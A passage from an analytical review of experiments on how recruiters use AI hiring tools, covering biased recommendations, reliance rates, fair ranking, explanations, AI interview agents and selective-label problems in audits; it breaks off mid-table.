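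### How weak reliance still changed who was hired

Without a tool, participants tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared among participants who had the fair model. Those who had the generic model shifted their choices towards men and Germans.

The two publications disagree on how far the generic model moved the gender balance. The conference paper reports that a preference for women turned into discrimination against them. The full report uses the same data, but its main text describes less discrimination against men, with a bias against women appearing among male participants. The safer reading is that the generic model removed the preference for women and may have reversed it. Both publications report that Italian applicants were at a disadvantage.

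People who followed a tool so little could still become less fair because of it. The applicants in a pair were often similar and the initial preferences were small, so a shift of a few points could change which group came out ahead. Unlike people's own errors, which scatter in all directions, the push from a biased tool is in the same direction every time. The EU AI Act requires human oversight, but a reviewer who often overrides a tool may look independent and still pass on some of its bias.

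The fair model did not remove German participants' preference for German applicants. This fits the formal model by Gillis and colleagues, in which a tool that ignores group membership does not change the user's beliefs about the groups.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested a theory that a fair tool could make a prejudiced person's discrimination more effective, and found no sign of this effect. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with a fair tool, a generic tool and no tool. The theory is that a precise score removes errors that would sometimes have helped the candidate the person is prejudiced against. Suppose a manager will hire a man unless the woman is at least two points better, and her true quality is 7 and his is 6. With an accurate tool, the manager sees a one-point difference and hires the man. Without it, the manager has to guess, and might rate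 her 8 and him 5 and hire her.

The same result casts doubt on another of the conference paper's conclusions, that participants followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own. If that were so, participants' preferences should have affected their choices more with the generic model than without it. The full report is also inconsistent on this point. In one passage the generic model has a larger effect on Italian participants' choices about nationality, and in another it has a larger effect on Germans'.

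Participants rated the two models as equally fair, although they had been told in the instructions that one could lead them to discriminate. How much they said they relied on the tool was unrelated to how much they had followed it.

### Why one group followed and the other did not

If about half of the professionals' choices would have matched the higher grade anyway, 55% agreement means the tool changed about 10% of the choices that would otherwise have gone against it. The equivalent figure for severe bias in the American study is 67% to 81%, but the studies differed in almost every respect that could affect how much people relied on the tool.

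| | Wilson and colleagues | Gaudeul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | American adults recruited online | Human resources and banking professionals |
| Candidates | Invented, equally qualified | Real people with different results |
| Material to read | Five résumés | Six facts about each of two applicants |
| Time limit | Four minutes for each job | None reported |
| Warning about bias | No | Yes |
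| Own criteria stated first | No | Yes |
| Pay | Flat rate of $8.65 | Partly based on the chosen applicant's result |

Comparing the two studies can't show which of these differences mattered, because they all changed at once. Results within each study and from other experiments help show whether some of them did.

Pay is the easiest to rule out. The professionals would have earned more by following either tool, so the incentive should have increased their reliance. The incentive could have reduced their reliance only if they wrongly thought they could choose better than the tool. Perhaps they did, since they reported an average confidence of about 3.3 out of 4 while choosing no better than chance.

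Professional experience has only weak support as an explanation. In the American study, people with more hiring experience were no more resistant to the biased advice, although few participants had much experience and they reported it on a three-point scale. The European professionals' skills did not help them predict who would be quick at sums. They may have been more confident than crowd workers without knowing more about the task, but no study has given both groups the same task.

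The effect of the warning about bias is hard to assess because everyone who used a tool received a description of it, so no group used the generic model without the warning. Participants did not follow the generic model less than the fair one or rate it as less fair, so the warning probably had little effect specific to the generic model. It could still have made participants wary of both tools. The generic model was also more accurate, which might have offset some of the distrust.

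The similarity of the candidates seems a better explanation. When four résumés look equally good, a recommendation may be the only thing that separates them. The European participants did not think their applicants were equal, because they could see differences in education, income and interview scores and had just stated how much each mattered. A third experiment, *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), falls between the two. In it, 294 people chose between pairs of candidates without being warned that the advice was biased. When the candidates' qualifications were comparable, people followed the advice 70% of the time. If they would have agreed with half of it anyway, that is a pass-through of about 40%.

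Even so, Kuhl and Bush's study differs from the European one in its participants and its lack of a warning, as well as in its candidates. Time pressure is a plausible explanation, but none of the three studies can test it. Reading five résumés in four minutes is hard, so a recommendation saves more effort than it does when comparing six facts. Asking people for their criteria first may also have reduced their reliance on the advice, by committing them to their own view before they saw any grades. Separating these explanations would require a single experiment that varies the time limit, the warning and the gap between candidates independently.

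### Noticing a bias and correcting it

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, gave people a better chance to correct the tool. Their 260 German-speaking participants, mostly without experience in human resources, saw eight male applicants for each of two jobs. A simulated algorithm had scored each applicant out of 100, and participants could raise or lower the scores with a slider.

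The researchers built the applicants in matched pairs with equivalent degrees and careers. In the unbiased version, the two applicants in each pair scored almost the same. In the biased version, applicants with Turkish names and photographs scored 10% lower than their German counterparts. Nothing else about the scoring changed, so any difference between the two groups of participants must come from the bias.

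Participants changed the scores more in the biased version, and on the whole they raised Turkish applicants' scores and lowered German ones. This is the most hopeful result among these experiments, but the effect was small, with the bias explaining less than 2% of the variation in how much people changed the scores. When applicants were analysed separately, the changes differed significantly between the two versions for only one of the two Turkish applicants, and also for three Germans and an applicant from neither background. Some participants may have sensed that the scores were unreliable without working out which applicants they disadvantaged.

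The study also shows why noticing a bias is a poor measure of correcting for it. People who had changed the scores more were no more likely to report the bias. When asked directly whether the algorithm had favoured German applicants, 41% of those with the biased version agreed, as did about 12% of those with the unbiased version. In Kuhl and Bush's experiment, only 8 of the 294 participants mentioned gender bias when asked an open question about whether they had noticed anything, although the tool had recommended the same gender in all 14 of the mixed pairs they saw with advice. An evaluator could therefore get a higher rate of detection by asking a more leading question.

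Kuhl and Bush had participants judge 20 pairs alone, 20 with biased advice, and then another 20 alone. In the last part, people who had seen plain recommendations leaned in the direction of the tool's bias, while those whose recommendations had come with reasons leaned the other way. A biased tool may therefore affect decisions a recruiter makes without it, and an evaluator who measures unaided choices only after people have used the tool will get a contaminated baseline.

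An employer's instructions may also matter. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the European professionals generally put their company's interests ahead of challenging its norms, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a tool. Wilkens and colleagues studied AI tools meant to increase diversity. They found that decisions promoted diversity only where the company also had explicit diversity guidelines, according to a summary from Wilkens's university, Ruhr University Bochum (*Publication in IJHRM*, 2025). Connie Zheng, a co-author of the study, likewise says in ZME Science's *Can AI help us reduce hiring bias?* that a tool will not produce more diverse hires for an organisation that pays no attention to diversity. The two studies suggest that a test should use the instructions recruiters will actually have, because the same tool could produce different results under different instructions.

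### Planting a bias to test a hybrid team

An employer could use the same method to test its own recruiters, with invented candidates so that no real applicant is harmed. The experiments show what such a test needs to produce a meaningful result.

The biased and unbiased versions of the tool should be equally accurate. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach achieved this fairly well by changing only one group's scores. The European experiment did not, because removing gender and nationality from the model also made its recommendations worse.

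It helps to bias the advice in both directions, because some recruiters who choose mostly men with a tool that favours men might have done so without it. If a tool that favours women shifts choices just as far the other way, as the reversed advice did in the American study, the tool must be the cause.

The test also needs two kinds of comparison. Pairs of equally qualified candidates show whether the tool settles close decisions. Neither choice in such a pair is wrong, so a recruiter can correct the bias only by noticing a pattern over many cases. In the second kind, the tool ranks a weaker candidate above a stronger one, and the recruiter can see the error in a single case. Suppose a recruiter catches nine in ten of these errors but follows the tool whenever two candidates look equal. This recruiter would score very well on a test made up only of clear errors, but with a tool that favoured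 men, would still choose the man in nearly every close decision between a man and a woman.

Zhao and Wei recommend comparing people who work alone, people who see only a prediction, and people who see a prediction with linked evidence. They also recommend recording decision time, correction rates and the severity of errors. Severity is useful because a recruiter who fixes ten trivial mistakes and misses one serious one will have a high correction rate. Warning recruiters about the bias should also be a separate condition. An employer who warns every recruiter will learn how they treat a tool they know to be biased, whereas in normal use they would probably assume it was fair.

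All these experiments showed people the advice whether or not they wanted it. On the recruitment platform that Kaya and Bogers studied, recruiters decide for each job whether to look at the recommendations, often based on how hard the job seems to fill. A pass-through measured in a test therefore applies only to jobs where recruiters look at the recommendations.

The employer also needs to combine the result with an audit of its actual tool, because an experiment with a planted bias doesn't measure the bias in that tool. Suppose an audit found that the tool preferred the man in 60% of equally matched pairs, and that recruiters would otherwise choose the man half the time. With a pass-through of 0.8, they would choose him in 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58% of such pairs. With a pass-through of 0.1, they would choose him in 51%. Experiments so far have found pass-throughs close to both 0.8 and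 0.1, so an employer can't safely use the value from someone else's study.

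## Experiments that vary the tool's quality, ranking and explanations

Besides bias, experimenters have varied how accurate the tool is, the order in which it lists candidates, and the reasons it gives. Some of these changes had a large effect on whom people chose.

### A model in which better advice means less effort

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a recruiter who can either accept the tool's advice or make the effort to examine a candidate properly. The tool gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. The density of scores is *m*·*s*^(*m*−1) for suitable candidates and *m*·(1 − *s*)^(*m*−1) for unsuitable ones, where *m* is the tool's precision. At *m* = 1 the score is pure noise, and as *m* grows it approaches certainty. If half of all candidates are suitable, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a candidate with score *s* is suitable:

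P = *s*^(*m*−1) / [*s*^(*m*−1) + (1 − *s*)^(*m*−1)]

A correct decision gives the recruiter a payoff of 1, and the effort of examining a candidate reduces the payoff by *C*, which is less than 1/2. The recruiter therefore examines a candidate only when P is between *C* and 1 − *C*, and otherwise follows the tool. The model assumes that this effort always reveals the right answer.

A more precise tool gives more scores that look conclusive, so the recruiter examines fewer candidates. Dell'Acqua proves that this can make the final decisions worse, until the tool is so good that its errors hardly matter. But by his formulas, the decisions don't get worse when half of the candidates are suitable.

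| Cost of effort | Tool's accuracy | Candidates the recruiter examines | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 40% | 91.0% |
| 0.3 | 87.5% | 16% | 93.8% |

The better tool does harm when checking takes little effort, because the recruiter follows it in many cases they would otherwise have checked perfectly. When checking takes a lot of effort, better advice helps because the recruiter was already following the tool in most cases.

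The assumption about effort is very strong, because it implies that a recruiter with a useless tool, who has to examine everyone, never makes a mistake. It also leads to Dell'Acqua's second theorem, that algorithm aversion improves decisions, because a recruiter who underrates the tool examines more people, and examining them can't make the decisions worse. He acknowledges that the assumption rules out cases in which the tool is more accurate than the recruiter. In his own experiment, one tool was right 85% of the time, and recruiters without a tool were right 72% of the time.

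### The experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters with at least a year's experience from a freelance platform and paid them an average of $40.25 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested adults' numeracy, so he knew which candidates were above the threshold. The recruiters clicked to open sections of each application, and the website recorded their clicks and time.

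Each recruiter was randomly assigned no tool or one of three tools, which were right in about 75%, 85% and 100% of cases. Software engineers had written the first two for an earlier experiment, and the third gave the true answer. Recruiters read how accurate their tool was before they started. They first judged four applications alone and eight with the tool, with feedback after each, and then judged 32 more without feedback. The results cover only those 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

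The table adds the estimated effect of each tool to the average for recruiters without one.

| | No tool | 75% tool | 85% tool | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Followed the tool | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

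Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the worse tool outperformed those with the better one. The difference in their decisions about whom to interview is 1 point and could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The conclusion depends on the measure in the last row, where the difference is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). On that measure, confidence raises the score for a right decision and lowers it for a wrong one. Two recruiters who invite the same people can therefore score differently, even though the outcome for applicants is the same.

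The results on time are much clearer, but they don't quite fit the paper's title. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent 1.4 seconds less per application than those with no tool, a difference well within chance, and opened as many sections. Those with the 75% tool stood out, taking about 50% longer. It seems more likely that the mediocre tool made recruiters hesitate than that the good one made them careless.

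The 75% tool raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 points among recruiters who described themselves as experienced and by 0.4 points among the others. The perfect tool helped experienced recruiters less, with a gain of 10.9 points compared with 16.8 for the others. Dell'Acqua attributes this pattern to experts being more willing to depart from advice, which helps when the advice is poor. That is plausible, but neither difference between the two groups is statistically reliable.

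### Collins's objection

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) compares the recruiters' accuracy with that of the tools alone. By his reading of the tables, the 75% tool was right as often alone as with a recruiter, and the 85% tool was about 11 percentage points less accurate when a recruiter used it. He argues that the employer should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one rather than try to keep them attentive.

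The rates at which recruiters followed the tools show how they lost those 11 points. If "following" means making the recommended decision, the accuracy identity implies that, for every 100 recommendations from the 85% tool, recruiters rejected about 18 of the 85 correct ones and corrected about 8 of the 15 wrong ones. With the 75% tool, they rejected about 23 of the 75 correct ones and corrected about 24 of the 25 wrong ones.

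Catching 24 errors out of 25 would be very surprising for people who were right only 72% of the time when working alone. Perhaps the weaker tool's mistakes were obvious to recruiters, and the kind of error mattered more than the number, as may have happened in Peng's experiment with biographies. Dell'Acqua may also have used a different measure of how often recruiters followed the tool, or the tool may have been less accurate on the 32 applications that counted. The published tables don't show which explanation is right.

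The results for the perfect tool also fit poorly with the idea that people stop paying attention when a tool is good. Its users had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they overrode it in 15% of cases, and every override was a mistake.

Collins also objects that the tools' descriptions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that the 85% tool had been performing "very well" and had made "a few" mistakes, and that the 75% tool had been performing "well" and had made "some". He suspects that people react little to the difference between 75% and 85%, so the wording may have produced the effect. The practice round can't have taught recruiters much about the difference, since in eight applications the 85% tool would make 1.2 errors on average and the 75% tool 2. A simple test would be to give the better tool the weaker tool's description. If recruiters then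 took longer and caught more errors, the employer could keep the better tool and change only its description.

Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more hopeful about the differences in time and effort. No replication or revised version appears to have been published. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary from Dell'Acqua's university, still cites the 2022 working paper and describes the results as "clear and striking". In *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, Ethan Mollick goes further and says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none. In the tables they did 2 points better, although that difference is not significant either.

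His remedy is harder to apply in real hiring, because usually no test has measured the ability that matters, and a recruiter may have information about the job that the tool lacks. But Dell'Acqua's main comparisons are between recruiters who had a tool and recruiters who had none, so they can't show that recruiters improve a tool's results.

### Moving women up the list

The order in which a tool lists candidates can also influence its users. Some vendors use "fair ranking", which moves people from an underrepresented group up the list. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) tested whether this changes who gets the job.

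The researchers chose three lists of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. One list was for moving furniture, one for staffing an event and one for shopping. Each had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the bottom half, so that a fair ranking would have an imbalance to correct. Then 1,079 people on Mechanical Turk, acting as employers, each picked four workers from all three lists, in order of preference.

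Each participant saw the lists in one of three orders: TaskRabbit's own, random, or fair. The fair ranking came from an algorithm that LinkedIn had tested. It fills each place from the top down with the highest-scoring person left, while keeping the share of women close to a target, here 42%. This put the women in second, fourth and sixth place on every list. All ten workers fitted on one screen, so nobody had to scroll to reach the women at the bottom.

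The table gives the percentage of choices that were women. Women were 30% of every list.

| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit | First choice: random | First choice: fair | All four: TaskRabbit | All four: random | All four: fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Shopping | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 |

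Fair ranking had a much larger effect on first choices than on all four choices together. Someone picking one person from ten often stops near the top of the list, but picking four means going further down anyway. For moving jobs, fair ranking raised the impact ratio for women from 0.27 to 0.89 for first choices, and from 0.71 to 0.93 over all four. An employer who tests a ranking on recruiters' first choices, then uses it to draw up shortlists of four, will therefore overestimate its effect.

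For first choices, random order did at least half as well as fair ranking. Much of the benefit probably came from undoing an order that had put women near the bottom.

The benefit of fair ranking also depended on who was on the list. On one list, several of the men had completed hundreds of jobs and the women far fewer. Fair ranking raised the women's share of all four choices for moving only from 16.5% to 18.4%, because participants could see the difference in experience and acted on it. On another list, nobody had completed more than two jobs, and the women's share rose from 11.9% to 21.6%. On the third, where the women looked at least as good as the men and already received nearly half of the choices, fair ranking reduced their share for event staffing from 49.2% to 46.9%.

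Some of the remaining gap came from the participants' own preferences. The researchers repeated the experiment with the genders swapped, so the three women's profiles now belonged to three men. On the list with the large differences in experience, the men received 23% of the choices for the moving job under fair ranking, compared with 18% for women with the same profiles. Sühr and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory.

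A few participants wrote that they had discriminated against a group in one job and made up for it in another. Averaging their choices over all three jobs would hide this discrimination, but a woman who applied for the moving job would still have been turned down.

### Slates with equal numbers of women and men

Balanced slates change how many women a recruiter sees, wherever they appear in the list. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng and colleagues tested them in 14 occupations with more than 4,900 participants. For each occupation, they wrote eight similar profiles and randomly gave each a male or female name, so that women and men were equally good on average. The slates were 25%, 50% or 75% women. Participants picked and ranked four of the eight to recommend to a friend.

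If gender makes no difference, about half of the people chosen from a balanced slate will be women. In ten of the occupations, women received between 47% and 54% of the choices. These occupations included plumbing and orthopaedic surgery, where about 4% and 5% of American workers are women. In those occupations, a shortage of women on the slate would be enough to explain a shortage among the people chosen.

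The other four occupations were obstetrician-gynaecologists (60% women chosen), nannies (58%), dermatologists (45%) and urologists (47%). For obstetrician-gynaecologists, female participants favoured women whether the slate was 25%, 50% or 75% women. The result for urologists is weaker than it looks because it comes almost entirely from six participants out of 100 who chose no women, and chance would produce one or two such participants.

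Peng and colleagues also conclude that people rarely show bias in their first choice and show it only in later ones, but their figures give little support for this. Women were 59% of first choices for obstetrician-gynaecologists and 60% of all choices, which is nearly the same. The first-choice result fell short of statistical significance because each participant made only one first choice.

In some occupations, men and women were biased in opposite directions, so the overall result looked neutral. A company that tests a tool on a mixed group of recruiters could therefore find no bias, then give the tool to a team of mostly men or mostly women whose choices are biased.

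The experiment does not show that a balanced slate works when a tool has to fill it from an unbalanced pool, the case Parasurama and Ipeirotis simulated. No tool recommended anyone, and because the names were random, the extra women were certain to be as good as the men they replaced.

### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

Many tools highlight the words or facts behind a recommendation, in the hope that a recruiter who sees a bad reason will reject the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues tested this in their experiment with professors' and teachers' biographies, varying only which words were highlighted.

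They trained two models on separate vocabularies. One could use only job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other could use only words that predict gender, such as "husband" and, less obviously, "dance". The researchers used only biographies on which the two models agreed. One group of participants saw the job-related words highlighted, another saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw no highlighting.

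Neither kind of highlighting made people more accurate or helped them tell wrong recommendations from right ones, even though they earned a bonus for correct answers. People who saw gendered words highlighted overrode more of the recommendations that matched stereotypes. For example, they classified more women as professors, whether or not the women were professors. This narrowed the gap between the error rates for men and women. People who saw job-related words highlighted made decisions that matched stereotypes more often, and the gap widened.

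Fairness could improve without any gain in accuracy because of how the researchers chose the biographies. The AI labelled six women as teachers, and three of them were professors. Someone who overrides two of those six labels at random will, on average, correct one error and create another. Accuracy stays the same, but more women are labelled as professors. If the AI had been right about five of the six, the same two overrides would usually have lowered accuracy. The fairer result therefore may not carry over to a tool that makes fewer mistakes.

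Participants rated the AI as fairer when the highlighted words were job-related, although its recommendations were identical. This should worry employers, because a vendor that removes gendered words from a tool's explanations may make recruiters more comfortable with the same errors.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) distinguishes direct bias, where a model uses a trait such as sex, from indirect bias, where it uses something correlated with that trait. Explanations helped people notice direct bias but not indirect bias, and tended to make them agree more with a biased model in both cases. Telling people about the problem helped with indirect bias. This is the more useful finding for hiring, because few vendors would let a tool use sex openly, but a career break or a women's college can easily serve as a proxy for sex.

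*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a broader review of explanation experiments, finds that explanations rarely help people and a tool together make better decisions than either would alone. Some studies report that people did better when advice came with an explanation, but it is often unclear whether they understood the advice or just followed a good tool more often, which would be harmful with a worse tool. Explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their decisions.

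Training may not stop people from misreading a tool's explanations. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), a study of explanations in recruiting software, found that human resources managers who knew more about AI had a lower objective understanding of what was on the screen. This is a correlation and may have several causes, but an employer shouldn't assume that the staff who are most comfortable with AI are reading its explanations correctly.

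### Reasons written by language models

Highlighted words at least come from the application, whereas a language model can write a fluent explanation about a candidate that doesn't describe what led to its recommendation.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) compared models' responses to matched résumés with different signs of identity. The researchers varied the name separately from the words that described the candidate, and measured the salary each model suggested and how often its written reasons used words for warmth or for agency (roughly, drive and competence). Changing the name shifted DeepSeek's suggested salaries by about 1.5% but had no detectable effect on either kind of wording. A recruiter checking those reasons for bias would have found nothing in these word choices to explain the difference in suggested salary.

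Differences in wording between the groups came mainly from the descriptive words on the résumés, partly because the model repeated them. When the researchers removed the adjectives that appeared in only one version of the résumés, most of the differences in warmth and agency were no longer significant. So an auditor who finds that a model describes women as "supportive" should first check whether the women's résumés use the word.

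Asking for reasons may also change the recommendation. A model that explains a candidate's strengths before giving a verdict generates that verdict from text that includes its own explanation. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) therefore tested hiring models with and without a request for two or three sentences of reasons, to see whether the size or direction of the bias changed. If an employer audits a tool with the reasons turned off and then turns them on, the audit does not cover the version its recruiters use.

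Both 2026 studies tested only models, so they can't show how recruiters respond to such reasons. An experimenter could find out by adapting the comparison that Zhao and Wei recommend, showing the reasons to only some recruiters and including cases where the tool is wrong.

### The wording of the advice

In *Designing Human-AI Systems*, Sánchez Olszewski (2024) asked 750 people in the United States and the UK to decide whether to interview business school graduates, with advice from a model that was 83% accurate. Some saw the model's estimate as a chance of success ("80% probability of success"), some as a chance of failure (20%), and some as both. He also presented the tool as "Maya", with a photograph of a woman, as a robot called ZAX-D2, or just as "AI".

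Describing the estimate in terms of success rather than failure made no significant difference to how often people agreed with the tool. He suggests that the grades and work experience on the screen drew attention away from the wording. A recruiter who saw only the tool's summary might react differently.

The paper's abstract reports that people were significantly less likely to agree with a human-like tool, but the evidence is thin. The difference was about 4%, with p just under 0.10, and appeared only among the 360 people who passed both attention checks. With three effects tested in three versions of the sample, one result at that level is about what chance would produce. The study measured only agreement, so even a real effect would not show whether "Maya" led to better or worse decisions.

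Some changes to the presentation matter a great deal and others may not matter at all, and the experiments so far give no general rule for telling which. Reordering a list of the same candidates more than doubled the share of women among first choices for moving jobs, and highlighting different words changed who benefited from overrides of the same recommendations. Tests should therefore cover the model together with its interface, its wording and the instructions that recruiters receive. If a vendor changes the presentation, the employer should treat the earlier test as out of date, even if the model has not changed.

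## Trials and records from real recruitment

In a laboratory experiment, participants judge the candidates the researcher gives them. In real recruitment, applicants can drop out, recruiters can ignore the tool, and the people hired go on to do the job well or badly. Some researchers have run randomised trials inside real recruitment processes, and others have analysed the records of tools already in use.

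### An AI voice agent as interviewer

The largest trial varied who conducted the interview. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms, on entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, a phone interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent followed the recruiters' guide of up to 14 topics, and applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

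Recruiters made offers to 8.70% of the 13,557 applicants assigned to a human interviewer and 9.73% of the 40,103 assigned to the agent. Applicants assigned to the agent were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to stay for a month.

Among applicants who accepted an offer, those whom the agent had interviewed were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be employed a month later. This suggests that recruiters did not make more offers simply by lowering their standards. Lower standards could also have produced more workers, but those workers should have been more likely to drop out. A revised version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), adds that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

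Why the agent helped is less clear. Its interviews were only slightly more likely to be comprehensive (42%, compared with 39% for recruiters). Recruiters gave higher interview scores to the people it had interviewed, mostly by marking them medium instead of low. They also gave the interview less weight in their decisions and the language test more. A test of the agent alone could have measured the difference in comprehensiveness, but not the change in how recruiters weighed the evidence.

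The trial changed who evaluated the applicants as well as who interviewed them. Recruiters evaluated the interviews they had conducted themselves, but applicants interviewed by the agent were evaluated by a recruiter who had never talked to them. Recruiters may judge a recording more carefully, or more generously, than a conversation they took part in. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that they needed about twice as much time to review the agent's interviews. To separate the effect of the interviewer from the effect of the evaluator, the researchers would have needed another group, in which one recruiter conducted the interview and a different one evaluated it.

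Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's university, says the agents detect relevant signals better than humans do. In the trial, the agents collected the information and human recruiters judged it. The trial is good evidence for dividing the work this way, at least in high-volume call-centre hiring, but it provides no evidence about letting the software choose candidates. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study ended.

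The company's recruiters did not foresee the result. In a survey after the trial, 48% predicted that people interviewed by the agent would be less likely to stay, and only 13% predicted they would be more likely to.

### A report on each candidate's skills

In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that interviews candidates and gives recruiters a report. Each interview lasts 30 to 40 minutes, and the tool rates the candidate on each required skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with micro1, the recruitment platform that owns the tool.

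The first experiment covered 1,108 people who had completed the AI interview for one of four technical jobs. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate either to a recruiter who saw the résumé and an automated résumé score, or to one who also saw the report. In the second experiment, which took place earlier in the hiring process, they randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job either to the ordinary process or to one that began with an invitation to the AI interview.

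In both experiments recruiters drew up the shortlists, and a hiring manager then interviewed everyone on them. The manager did not know which group a candidate came from and did not see the report.

| | Recruiter sees the report or not | Applicant invited to the AI interview or not |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates shortlisted | 140 | 70 |
| Passed the final interview, without AI | 29% | 34% |
| Passed the final interview, with AI | 46% | 54% |
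| Difference in points (standard error) | 17.5 (8.5) | 20.0 (11.8) |

These percentages come from small samples. In the second experiment, 19 of 35 people passed compared with 12 of 35, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time (p = 0.149). The evidence for the first result is stronger (p = 0.034), but the margin of error puts the difference anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

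Aka and colleagues also report larger estimates of 28.7 and 26.2 points, adjusted for candidates' résumé scores and other characteristics. The unadjusted figures are more useful to an employer. Recruiters who saw the report chose people with weaker résumés because it showed that those people had the skills, so the weaker résumés are part of the tool's effect.

Each recruiter worked in only one condition, so the first experiment also compares one set of recruiters with another. For the second experiment, the paper describes a 70/30 split, but 74% of the applicants analysed were in the AI group, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The researchers had removed everyone who applied more than once, which may explain the difference. Nearly all the measured characteristics were balanced between the groups.

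To check the tool's ratings separately, the researchers had an outside programmer read 60 interview transcripts. The programmer agreed with the tool in 96.1% of cases about whether a candidate had shown any knowledge of a skill. This supports the ratings but doesn't show whether recruiters chose better people after seeing them, which matters more. They probably did, if the hiring managers' verdicts are a good guide, but nobody recorded how well the successful candidates did the job.

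### Who completes the application

A hiring tool can change the pool of candidates before it scores anyone. For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) advertised a real web developer job in the United States and invited 726 interested people to answer five written questions. The invitations differed only in the stated evaluator, which was either AI or a hiring team.

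| | Told that a hiring team would evaluate | Told that AI would evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Women who completed the application | 52% | 69% |
| Men who completed the application | 60% | 48% |
| Women among completed applications | 22% | 29% |

The effect on completion was 30 points larger for women than for men (standard error 9). The final share of women rose from 22% to 29%, but this change could be due to chance (p = 0.11). In a separate survey, women working in technology expected more bias from human evaluators than from AI, which may explain why more of them completed the application. An audit of the tool would miss this effect because it would start with the completed applications.

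The researchers then asked 507 people in the technology industry, most with experience of hiring decisions, each to give four applicants a score out of 100. These scores helped determine who got an offer. Some evaluators saw the applicants' first names, some saw the names and the tool's scores, and some saw neither.

Women scored 2.9 points lower than men when names were shown, and there was no gap when names were hidden. When both names and the tool's scores were shown, the gap was 1.1 points and not significant. Avery and colleagues conclude that the tool closes the gap, but the evidence for this is not strong. After adjustment for applicants' characteristics, the gap shrank by 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.1. The effect is clearer among the highest scores, which matter most for a shortlist. At the 90th percentile, women went from 3.0 points behind men to 4.6 points ahead,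 a change of 2.7 standard errors.

The same data give a rough measure of how much evaluators relied on the tool. Their average score was 73 without the tool's scores and 56 with them, while the tool's average was 31, so their average moved about 40% of the way towards the tool's. Lowering everyone's score by the same amount would not change who gets hired, so this figure doesn't show how many choices the tool altered.

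The format of an interview can matter more to applicants than who evaluates it. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs to no interview, a live online interview, or a one-way interview, in which they recorded answers with no interviewer present. One-way interviews reduced the share who continued by 45 percentage points and live ones by 17. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a one-way interview, and many of the best-qualified applicants also dropped out. Mentioning AI attracted women in the earlier trial, but an employer that combines AI scoring with recorded interviews can't assume the same result.

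At micro1, 75% of the people invited to the AI interview did not complete it. Aka and colleagues estimate that the process took 53 hours of applicants' time for every hour it saved recruiters. Those who did not complete the interview do not seem to have been weaker applicants, since predicted chance of passing had little to do with completion. Applicants who completed the interview and failed were more likely to report a new job five months later than those who never completed it (21% vs. 16%), perhaps because they were looking harder for work.

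In the Philippine trial, 78% of the applicants who could choose their interviewer chose the AI agent, and they had lower test scores than those who chose a person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, a summary of further work with the same recruitment company, reports that letting applicants choose benefits employers and highly skilled applicants but puts less experienced applicants at a disadvantage.

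### Selective labels

Employers usually have records of how their staff perform, but only for the people they hired. A test that compares a tool's old scores with later performance therefore leaves out the applicants who were rejected. Researchers call this problem selective labels.

Suppose 100 people apply and a tool gives half of them a high score. The recruiter hires 30 of the high scorers without looking closely, but hires a low scorer only after an outstanding interview.

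| Tool's score | Applicants | Truly suitable | Hired | Suitable among those hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
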